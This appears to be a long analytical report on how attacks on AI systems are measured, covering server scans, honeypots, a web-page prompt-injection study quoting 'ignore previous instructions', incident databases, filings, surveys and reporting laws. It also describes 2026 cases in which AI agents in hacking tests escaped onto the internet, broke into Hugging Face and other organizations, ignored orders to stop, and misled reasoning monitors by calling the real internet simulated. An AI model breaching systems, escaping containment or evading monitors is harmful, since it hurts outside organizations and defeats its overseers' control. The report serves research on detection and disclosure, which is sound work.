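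From February 2025 to February 2026, the team contacted every public IPv4 address (the older, still common type of internet address) once a day on Ollama's usual port. When a server answered, they asked which models and which version of Ollama it was running. Data collection failed on three days.

They found 152,137 addresses over the year, but only 16,059 on the last day. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on just one day. A cloud server can change its address, so the same machine may account for several addresses. Quoting the yearly total instead of the last day's count could make the problem look nine times as large.

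The scans also show that operators seldom update these servers. The team looked at addresses running versions old enough to have one of five known flaws. Depending on the flaw, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the addresses later showed a fixed version. The real share of operators who upgraded is probably somewhat higher, since the team couldn't follow a server that changed its address at the same time. But over the whole year, the most common version was still one from 2024.

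The security company Intruder used public logs of website certificates to find about two million hosts, according to its article for The Hacker News. More than 5,200 of the servers were running Ollama and listed a connected model. Intruder sent each of these the prompt "Hello", and 31% answered. It also found more than 90 open platforms for managing AI agents, some of them in government and finance, where a stranger could have changed what the agents did. Intruder sells scans of this kind, so it isn't a neutral observer when it calls AI infrastructure the most vulnerable it has ever investigated. Still, its result shows that many servers that look open don't respond to a simple request.

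An exposed server isn't necessarily vulnerable. A university may deliberately let anyone use a small model, so a stranger who sends it a question isn't doing anything the operator meant to prevent. A hospital that leaves the same kind of server open by mistake has a serious weakness, but a scanner gets the same response from both. The CVE list has an entry for Ollama's missing password check, but it doesn't show whether a particular exposed server is vulnerable.

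Internet scans measure exposure, not attacks. A scan can show that a hospital's server has been open since March, but not whether an attacker has used it. Scans also miss servers on unusual ports or IPv6 addresses, and they can count decoys as real servers. At least one company had Ollama decoys online during the year of Xu and colleagues' scans.

### What arrives at a decoy

That company was GreyNoise, which sells data about internet attacks. A decoy server, or honeypot, has no customers, so anyone who contacts it is scanning the internet, has reached it by mistake or is looking for something to use. Intruders who can't tell a decoy from a real server will probably treat both the same way, although an attack on a decoy is not an attack on a system in use.

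Three groups published results from decoys that imitated AI servers:

| Decoys run by | Period | What they recorded | How the group judged visitors | Requests that only looked around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 sessions | History of their addresses and traces of their software | At least 88% |
| Zenity Labs | 22 February to 3 June 2026 | About 60,000 checks that a server was working and 31,000 requests for lists of models | Public lists of suspicious addresses | All or nearly all |
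| Elzer and colleagues | 29 June to 20 September 2026 | 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses | What the requests tried to do | At least 79% |

The last column doesn't give the share of visitors who were harmless, because criminals also look around before they attack. In GreyNoise's data, two addresses produced 80,469 of the sessions in eleven days. They sent more than 73 models innocent questions, such as how many states there are in the United States, apparently to see which models would answer. GreyNoise had previously seen the same addresses try to exploit more than 200 software flaws, and it concluded that a professional attacker was making a list of targets.

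Another campaign looked much more like an attack, though GreyNoise thought the senders were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters. They tried to make GreyNoise's servers contact an outside address, which would have shown that the servers had a flaw. GreyNoise based its assessment on their use of a standard testing service to receive the replies. The requests came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but almost all of them had the same software fingerprint.

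The polite questions probably came from criminals and the exploit attempts from researchers, so an analyst who classified requests only by their content would have misidentified both groups.

Zenity Labs, the research arm of an AI security company, ran decoys for Ollama and three other AI products. It suspected the traffic was malicious because other security services had flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. This is limited evidence, since a researcher who scans the whole internet can also be flagged. The evidence against one visitor is stronger, because it tried to get in with 40 different access keys, including a well-known default, while sending a harmless "hello" to 31 models in about 23,000 requests.

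The most detailed study is *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), from the Technical University of Denmark. The researchers put two decoys in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. They looked for requests that went beyond ordinary scanning, but made no general attempt to identify the people behind them.

In 55 cases, a visitor entered a file path where a model's name should have been. Some of these paths pointed to places where a real server might keep its passwords or cloud credentials. Other visitors tried to install cryptocurrency miners. A few tried to create a model that would tell its users about a security flaw and ask them to donate bitcoin. Visitors tried to download, create, upload or delete a model in 3,983 requests, or 1.4% of the total. Some of the other requests were also attacks, so 1.4% isn't the attack rate.

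The total number of requests is a poor guide to the number of attackers. The typical address sent two or three requests to a decoy, but one sent 63,690. About 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four decoys, so anyone running a single decoy would have missed many of them. Some of these addresses may have belonged to the same people.

### Intruders who recognize a decoy

The Danish decoys had no AI model behind them. The simpler pair gave the same answer to every prompt, and the other pair could also do basic arithmetic and repeat a phrase on request. This made the decoys cheap and safe to run. But many visitors began by testing them with a sum or a word to reverse, and someone who got a strange answer had little reason to continue.

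The team recorded only 19 prompts asking for harmful material, such as a recipe for methamphetamine. Few people may have wanted such material, or those who did may have checked the quality of the model's answers first and left before asking for it.

AI agents may make decoys less reliable. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the AI models behind attacks, describes an earlier test of an agent built to break into computers. The agent recognized 19% of open-source decoys without help and 97% when its prompt listed clues to look for. If attackers start giving their agents such prompts, decoys will record fewer attacks even if real servers get just as many.

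Decoys are among the few defenses that depend almost entirely on obscurity. Elzer and colleagues published their code so that others could check and extend their work, but this also lets attackers study how the decoys respond. The researchers could change those responses with fairly little effort, though, and a decoy that some attackers recognize can still catch the rest.

### Instructions planted on web pages

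Prompt injections on public web pages are easier to find than most attacks on models, because anyone can read the pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and their colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines and checked all the matches, partly by hand and partly in groups.

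About half of the 31,206 matches were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The other 15,387 were real instructions to AI systems, on 11,722 pages. In Common Crawl alone, the team found them on about eight pages per million. Roughly 70% were in parts of a page that browsers don't display.

Most weren't attempts to steal anything:

| Purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
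| Disrupting an AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 |
| Promoting a product, person or website | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |

The numbers add up to more than 15,387 because one instruction can have several purposes. The two defensive purposes, protecting material and detecting bots, therefore account for between 27% and 47% of the total. Some of the disruption may also be defensive. The most common instruction was to return random numbers, which a website owner might add just to annoy companies that copy the site. In Common Crawl, the website's own operator had planted about 81% of the instructions.

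These instructions seldom worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 tests in which 13 models summarized pages containing them. The highest success rate was 8%, for smaller models reading plain text. When the input included the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Attackers who adapt their wording to a particular model succeed much more often, as the contests with AI agents showed.

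The search could find only wording that resembled its list of phrases. The team reports that 99% of the instructions openly told the model to abandon its task, but the figure is high partly because many of the search phrases did the same. The search would probably have missed an attacker who wrote "invoices from this supplier should also go to the following address".

The 13 attempts to steal data are also a poor measure of the danger for a mail assistant. Someone who wants a hospital's letters can email instructions to the hospital, which is more direct than planting them on a public website and hoping that the hospital's assistant reads them. Common Crawl doesn't collect private email, so it would miss these attacks.

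### Attacks in a private conversation

Catalogs, scans and decoys work best for attacks on servers because these attacks often have a recognizable form. A request for a password file looks suspicious whoever sends it. Attackers also tend to try the same exploit on thousands of machines, so some requests will reach a decoy. Other people can then compare what they saw, and the flaw may get a CVE number.

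A jailbreak usually has none of these features. A novelist or someone who wants to make a poison could ask a chatbot to continue the same story about a chemist explaining her work, and whether the request counts as an attack may depend on the next ten messages. Only the user and the company that runs the service normally see the conversation, so internet scans can't reach it. The user also has no reason to try the prompt on a stranger's server when the chatbot is already answering.

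Prompt injection by email is just as hard to observe. Elzer and colleagues saw no prompt injections hidden in outside material over 84 days, but their decoys had no mailbox to receive such material and no model to read it. Their count of zero is therefore almost no evidence of how common such attacks were elsewhere.

They plan to build decoys that imitate AI agents. A decoy meant to catch the attack that most concerns a hospital would need a working mail assistant, convincing fake letters from patients, and an address that criminals had a reason to write to.

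## Incident databases, victim surveys and mandatory reports

Scans and decoys can't detect attacks inside a hospital's mail assistant. Outsiders usually learn about such an attack only if someone reports it, for example a journalist in an article, a user in a screenshot, a manager in a survey, or a company in a report required by law. Whoever reports it must first know that it happened.

### Databases built from the news

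The AI Incident Database (AIID) records events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and numbers each one. By the end of July 2026, the highest number was 1,618. The database relies on media reports, so it probably undercounts incidents, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*.

The database had added 148 incidents since May, which Atherton (2026) sorted by theme in *AI Incident Roundup*. The largest groups were scams and impersonation (27) and political influence (25). Only 11, or 7%, came under agents, cybersecurity and "operational misuse".

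Most of those 11 may not have been attacks on AI systems, since only three have titles that clearly describe one. Someone reportedly hid instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labor court, someone used a prompt in Morse code to get $200,000 in tokens from a trading bot, and hackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support bot. In at least three others, criminals used AI to attack something else, and in another an agent ignored its user's orders to stop deleting emails. The share of new entries that concern attacks on AI systems could therefore be as low as 2%.

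The database is also growing faster. Atherton reports that it added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026 and 109 from February to April. It then added 148 from May to July, a 36% increase. But at least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of faked election videos there and then worked backward through the local news. Without those 15, the increase is 22%. Even that figure means little, since the previous quarter's total also included incidents found through a deliberate search of Balkan news. Atherton warns that such clusters don't measure how often harm occurs.

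The second large collection belongs to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, and is almost entirely automated. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them by event. Language models then classify each event that involves AI as an "incident", which caused harm, a "hazard", which could plausibly cause harm, or neither. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. Later articles are likely to create a second entry, so the monitor may count a breach that stays in the news for months several times.

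In mid-November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. Of 17 entries dated 9 or 10 November, it classified six as hazards, including Norway's limits on new data centers and a forecast of job losses in Germany. Only one of the 17 was about a break-in at an AI service, which exposed data from more than 100 Korean corporate accounts. Seventeen entries are too few to estimate a percentage, but they illustrate how little of the total concerns attacks on AI.

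The monitor also counts some tests as incidents. OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* classifies Booz Allen Hamilton's experiment with Chinese programming models as an incident because attackers could exploit the insecure code the models wrote, although the experiment involved no attack. Its AI-written summary says all four Chinese models wrote worse code for US government users, but Help Net Security reported this for only three. The OECD says it doesn't verify the information in the monitor.

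Both collections miss attacks that never make the news. *Scheming in the wild* argues that databases like these favor events that are new or emotional, have a human story, or caused measurable harm. A $200,000 theft is much more likely to make the news than a prompt injection that fails or that copies one patient's letter without anyone noticing.

Several public charts use the same data. Our World in Data's count comes from the AIID, and so do the reports that MIT's tracker sorts by type of risk, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). A rise in all three is therefore only one piece of evidence.

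### What listed companies tell investors

In the United States, companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have to describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Companies can be sued over these filings, so they might be expected to admit more in them than elsewhere. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, checked whether the filings had mentioned the kinds of harm that the companies' AI systems later caused.

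They combined the AIID, the OECD monitor and a third database, then removed duplicates, hazards and events that didn't involve AI. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016. They also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies. A language model assigned each incident and each passage about AI harm in the filings to one of 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or attacks on AI systems. People checked 100 incidents and 100 passages, and their labels agreed closely with the model's.

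For 1,901 incidents, the company had made filings both before and after the event. The researchers looked for the incident's type of risk in the filings in force when it began and again in the next one:

| Did the filings mention this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |
| Both before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |

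The filings covered attacks on AI systems somewhat better than average. These attacks are one of six types for which the filings missed between 30% and 42% of incidents. But a company can mention a type of risk in a filing without admitting that anything happened. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

The attack on Meta's support bot shows the difference. Meta's annual report in January 2026 had warned of prompt injection, so the study counts the attack as disclosed both before and after. In April, Meta changed its wording from saying that its AI work "may introduce" new risks to saying that it had introduced them. It didn't mention the attack. (The filing came out 13 days after the account takeovers began, so Meta may not have known about them yet.)

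The share of incidents that filings missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, mostly because companies warned about more types of risk. Companies added a type of AI risk to their filings 972 times, and only 6% of these additions came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. Nearly all the additions came after 2022, once ChatGPT had made AI risks a standard subject for company lawyers. An investor would learn little from the longer lists about whether anyone had attacked the company.

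The study's result depends on how closely a filing has to match an incident. The filings missed 50% of incidents, or 26% if any mention of AI harm counts as a match. They would have missed more than half if a filing had to describe the particular kind of system involved, because almost half of the valid matches rely on general sentences such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed."

Three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI, which wasn't in the sample because it was private, was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. The study also doesn't claim that any company broke the law, since an incident that is serious for its victims may be too small to matter to Alphabet's investors.

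For attacks, an even bigger limitation is that the study starts with incidents that are already public. It shows that companies seldom confirm press reports, but it can't count attacks that neither the press nor the companies have mentioned.

### Screenshots on social media

Users sometimes publish evidence that newspapers and companies would not. *Scheming in the wild* collected about 3.4 million posts from X between October 2025 and March 2026. Each post mentioned AI and something alarming, and included a picture or a link to a chatbot conversation. One language model cut these to 183,420 posts, and a second scored those from 0 to 9 for evidence that an AI system had deceived its user or disobeyed instructions. The 895 posts that scored at least 5 described 698 separate incidents.

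Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about the subject doesn't fully explain the increase. But several companies released new AI agents during those months, and people may have used agents more. The researchers didn't know the total number of conversations, so they couldn't calculate a rate.

The method also mostly excludes attacks. Its scoring guide classifies jailbreaks and deliberate misuse as "noise" and assigns them a score of 1. A few attacks were still included because the agent itself behaved so badly. In one, someone talked an agent into handing over about $270,000 in cryptocurrency.

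X is a poor place to look for attacks on hospitals because many of its users are programmers and AI enthusiasts. The sample therefore probably contains too many programming agents and too few systems in health care, education and government. Even among programmers, many who see something odd don't post about it.

Prompt injection attacks may also go unreported because their victims don't notice them. A programmer whose agent deletes a folder notices at once and can post a screenshot. But if instructions in an email make a hospital's mail assistant forward a patient's letter, the staff may see no sign of it, and the attacker has no reason to publish anything.

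### Asking organizations whether anyone attacked them

A survey can reach organizations that would never talk to a journalist, particularly if it promises anonymity. In 2023 Kathrin Grosse and colleagues published an early survey that asked 139 people who worked with machine learning in industry about attacks on their systems. A sample of that size can show that attacks happen outside laboratories, but it can't measure their frequency well. If seven of the 139 reported an attack, for instance, the estimated rate would be 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. The people who build a model also may not hear about attacks on it.

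A larger sample wouldn't capture attacks that the victims never noticed. Suppose a government surveys 1,000 hospitals, and attackers have targeted the AI assistants of 200 of them. If 60 of those noticed something wrong and 40 of the 60 worked out that it was an attack, the survey will find that 4% of hospitals were attacked, when the true figure is 20%, even if every hospital answers honestly.

A survey should therefore let people answer "don't know" and report how many did. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 hospitals say yes, 700 say no and 250 don't know. Even if every yes and no is correct, the share that suffered an attack could be anywhere from 5% to 30%. A report that left out the "don't know" answers would give it as 6.7% and hide this uncertainty. It would also help to ask whether the hospital keeps logs of what its assistant reads and sends, because a "no" from a hospital without logs is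 very weak evidence that it wasn't attacked.

The wording of a survey question matters at least as much as the sample. "Has your organization had an AI-related security incident?" could cover a prompt injection, an employee who pasted a patient's letter into a chatbot, or a criminal who imitated the director's voice by phone. Only the first is an attack on an AI system. A better question would name the system and the act, such as "In the past 12 months, has anyone tried to make an AI system you use ignore its instructions or reveal information?"

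Surveys by companies that sell security products tend to produce high figures. Vendors have an incentive to ask broad questions, which lead to more alarming headlines and suggest a larger market. They may also recruit respondents through their own mailing lists or seek out security staff at large companies, who are more likely than the average manager both to face attacks and to notice them.

Careless answers also inflate the figures when few organizations have been attacked. If 2% of organizations have suffered an attack and 3% of the others tick "yes" by mistake, the survey will show about 5%. Victims who tick "no" by mistake affect the result much less, because there are so few of them. Government surveys have this problem too, but a government can at least choose organizations at random and publish its questions.

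### Reports that only a regulator sees

Laws can compel a company to report an incident that it would rather keep quiet. The main new laws on AI all do this for some developers, but their definitions leave out many attacks:

| Law | Who reports | What they must report | To whom, and how fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities, "without undue delay" | No requirement to publish reports |
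| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or violations of fundamental rights | National authorities, within 2 to 15 days | No requirement to publish reports |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, plus some cases in which a model deceives its developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An anonymous annual summary, starting in 2027 |
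| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | Safety incidents, under a law that builds on California's | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Annual reports by that office |

Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and SB 53 since January 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so Article 73 will produce few reports before then.

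California defines reportable attacks narrowly. If intruders steal a model's weights, that part of the law requires the developer to report it only if someone dies or is hurt as a result. A theft that hurt nobody could still give criminals a copy of the model without its filters. The EU's voluntary code of practice for Article 55 goes further and treats a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, as reportable.

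These laws probably wouldn't cover a leak from the hospital's mail assistant. The hospital isn't a model developer, and sorting mail isn't a use the EU classifies as high-risk. In Europe the hospital would usually have to tell the data protection authority about leaked letters within 72 hours, and it might have to tell the patients too. But the authority's statistics might count the case as an ordinary data breach, with no sign that an AI system had sent the letters.

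Even when a law covers an attack, the public may never hear of it. As Allmendinger and colleagues point out, reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems go to the EU's authorities, not to the public. Suppose 30 reportable attacks happen in a year and three make the news. If a new law leads companies to report 20 of them to a regulator, the regulator learns far more, but anyone who counts public reports still finds three. An anonymous summary would show readers the figure of 20, but a purchasing officer still couldn't tell how many of those attacks involved the product she was about to buy.

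A company may be more candid with a regulator that keeps its reports confidential, but publishing reports can also improve safety. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Mines already had to report those records to the government, so making them more visible seems to have helped. An AI regulator could publish each product's name and number of incidents after a delay, without describing how the attacks worked.

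### Which of these figures could show a trend

The AIID is the least suitable, because its editors decide each quarter where to look. Its dates also tend to be late. For incidents where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date in the databases, the database date was typically 117 days later, and for a quarter of them at least 485 days later. The most recent year will therefore look quieter than it was until the editors catch up.

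The OECD monitor has used much the same automated method since November 2024, and its staff are reclassifying older events to match. Its data could eventually show trends in news coverage. The OECD says that incidents have recently had more coverage but have made up a smaller share of all AI news. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* also tracks the share of coverage for each of 14 themes, including cyberattacks. A theme's share can fall even when its coverage grows. If stories about cyberattacks rise from 100 to 150 while all incident stories double from 1,000 to 2,000, the share falls from 10% to 7.5%.

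The monitor's size is also hard to interpret. The OECD reports about 10 new incidents and hazards a day in one part of its description and 30 in another. An earlier copy of the OECD list, whose first entry was dated 29 September, had about 17,991 entries, so the list grew by about 22 a day over the next six weeks.

Searches of X could show a trend in what users notice if the researchers keep the same search terms and scoring model and can find out how much people use AI agents. To count attacks, they would have to write a new scoring guide. Company filings are unsuitable because the warnings in them have changed much faster than the admissions.

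Mandatory reports could become the best source of data on the worst incidents, because the law fixes which companies must report and what counts as an incident. But a state like California may receive only a handful of reports a year, too few to tell a real change from chance.

A government survey that asks a random sample of organizations the same questions every year is the best prospect for tracking ordinary attacks on systems like the hospital's. It would still miss attacks that nobody had noticed, but if it also asked about logs and monitoring, analysts could compare organizations with similar monitoring from one year to the next. If reported attacks fell among hospitals that kept full logs in both years and used their assistants about as much, that would be decent evidence that those hospitals were suffering fewer attacks.

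## Security failures of 2026 that came to light through later review

Most of the security failures that AI developers disclosed between July and September 2026 were attacks by AI agents, not on AI systems. While developers were testing how well the agents could hack, some agents reached the internet and broke into the systems of real organizations. A count of attacks on AI systems would omit these cases, but they show how long a serious failure can go unnoticed, even at a developer that keeps detailed transcripts of what its agents do.

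OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough dates to compare four cases:

| What happened | When | When the developer found out | When the public found out | What led to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems | January | August | 9 September | Anthropic was collecting transcripts for an outside review |
| Three other Claude models broke into three organizations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its logs |
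| OpenAI's agents took over a service in its own test environment | 26 June | 5 July, after an alert on 27 June | 26 August, in detail | OpenAI was investigating the Hugging Face breach |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | The victim published first |

In none of the four did a report required by law bring the case to light.

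### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was testing whether two of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents weren't supposed to have open internet access, but on 8 July some of them gained it through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. They guessed that Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, might have solutions to their test tasks. By 13 July they had taken over parts of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

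Hugging Face detected the intrusion, but its own logs weren't enough to identify the source. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It had also told law enforcement, although it didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but still didn't know which model the attacker was using.

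OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged odd activity in the test environment, with no apparent link to Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

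OpenAI told the public about the attack on 21 July, eight days after it ended. That was quick, but OpenAI had already missed several chances to prevent the attack.

### Warnings that OpenAI saw and didn't act on

Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to pass messages and reach other machines. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

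The agents overloaded Artifactory, and it crashed on 4 July. The next day responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, blocked the routes they knew about and told Artifactory's maker, JFrog, about the flaw. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents found another way out on 8 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI detected the signs each time but didn't recognize what they meant. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, although responders had seen it on 27 June.

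This kind of mistake is easier to make during a hacking test, because testers expect to see suspicious activity. A hospital's mail assistant that started probing the network would stand out much more. This explanation fits the June alert well, but it fits July less well, when responders knew that agents had taken over one of OpenAI's own services.

In July the agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. One of the Artifactory flaws they exploited there, which played no part in the Hugging Face breach, later received the number CVE-2026-66384. Because the flaw is in JFrog's product, a customer who searched the CVE list for OpenAI's models would probably not find it, and anyone who did would learn about a bug in Artifactory, not about OpenAI's agents.

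### How Anthropic found breaches that nobody had noticed

Fortune (2026) also reported that OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Claude's task in the tests was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the test environment, Claude's instructions incorrectly stated that it had no internet access.

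Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 test runs the company examined. Anthropic started its search on 23 July and had found all three by the next day. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organization's application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

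This was mainly a failure of detection, on both sides. The earliest incidents happened in April, so Anthropic had the evidence for between 84 and 113 days before it looked. The two organizations it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. The public registry where Mythos 5 published its package automatically removed it after about an hour, but apparently nobody connected the package with an AI agent, and outsiders might have taken it for ordinary malware.

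Disclosure was quick by comparison. Anthropic began notifying the victims three days after it found the incidents and told the public three days later.

Occasional spot checks would probably have missed these incidents. If Anthropic had read a random 1% of the 141,006 runs, it would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six affected runs. For an even chance, it would have had to read about 15,400 runs. The affected runs would also have been slow to read, since each contained roughly 10 to 34 hours of activity.

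### The incident that the search missed

Anthropic's July search covered only the runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. It had used an AI agent to find those runs, and the agent missed one set. Anthropic's staff discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The missing set included a fourth breach, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task.

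Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. According to Anthropic, the first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Stan (2026) reported the results in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* the day after Anthropic published them.

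The July search covered 141,006 runs, about 0.03% of the 481 million transcripts in the later, wider search. Those runs were a sensible place to start because most of the 481 million transcripts came from work that had little to do with hacking. The wider search included "many" of Anthropic's other evaluations, but not all of them.

Finding all four known incidents again is a useful but weak check on the search. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, which makes them easier to find than incidents nobody knows about. A better check would be to hide invented incidents among the transcripts without telling the people who design the search. And because the first stage looked for internet access, the search can't rule out failures that didn't involve it.

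A reviewer can also find the right transcript and misread it. Anthropic tested some new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to classify its actions as doing no real harm.

Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In July they described the breaches as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, partly because Claude had repeatedly called the real internet simulated. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the breaches to both the company's security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions. In September, Anthropic wrote that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Anyone who had recorded the July cases in a database as simple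 configuration errors would have had to reclassify them.

A hospital could review its mail assistant in a similar way, by listing every address the assistant has written to and checking the unfamiliar ones. It would have to include every mailbox, since the breach may be in one that someone forgot. It would also need old logs. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, the evidence of the January breach would have been gone before anyone looked for it.

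The hospital's own assistant is not necessarily as likely to attack strangers as the models in these tests. OpenAI and Anthropic ran the tests without the safeguards on their public products, and both say those safeguards would have caught or blocked the behavior. These are the companies' own assessments, but Anthropic tested its claim and found that the filters it uses with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July. The filters in its programming agent's automatic mode would have blocked two.

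### More than 100 notified organizations

More cases came out in August and September. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. This time the tester told the public before the developer did.

In late September, OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed several more incidents, in which agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, broken into an Australian government website and tried to hack other sites, including some belonging to the US government. Some of the information came from OpenAI and some from reporters at Reuters and the New York Times. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* also mentions disclosures by Google. It gives no dates for the attacks at Google or in Australia,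 but says companies announced most of the year's incidents weeks or months late.

OpenAI was by then reviewing its agents' past activity, as Anthropic had done. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations by 26 September. The number became widely known only in early October, through stories such as Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

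OpenAI's agents did not necessarily break into all 100 of the organizations it notified. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) quotes the company as saying that in some cases models had used internet access in unintended ways, or had lacked what in retrospect were the ideal restrictions. Such cases could include an agent that only sent unwanted requests to a public website. OpenAI still considered the Hugging Face breach the most severe case it had found, but it was analyzing about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and had said that the review could take months, so the number of affected organizations could still grow.

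### The report of tens of thousands of incidents

On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios story *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Mills's sources said that many of these incidents hadn't become public and that the total could rise well beyond tens of thousands.

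The number needs several qualifications, most of which are in the story itself. All the sources are unnamed. The incidents include both failed and successful attempts to get around restrictions, and some happened in tests where the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents aren't known to have caused harm outside the companies.

A developer that runs enough tests can reach such a total even if its models seldom misbehave. Mills gives the example of Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment, where Anthropic had designed the tasks to be impossible to complete without escaping. At that rate, 20,000 attempts would take about 1.3 million runs. The sources said that Anthropic and other companies each run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, and the total also includes other kinds of misbehavior at more than one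 company. The figure is therefore plausible, but it is weak evidence of how often an agent misbehaves in ordinary use.

The figure of 20,000 from Mills's sources doesn't contradict Anthropic's count of four. Anthropic counted cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other people's systems, whereas Mills's sources counted almost any worrying step, including ones that never left a test environment. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 is a number of organizations. A chart comparing the three figures would mostly show differences in what people had counted.

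For the same reason, it would be unfair to say that the companies admitted to a handful of incidents and hid tens of thousands. When an agent tries and fails to get past a filter in a test designed to prompt such attempts, the developer learns something useful, but few people would expect the company to announce it. The undisclosed incidents that matter most are the ones that affected someone outside the company, and Mills's sources didn't say how many there were.

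### Do the disclosures show that openness works?

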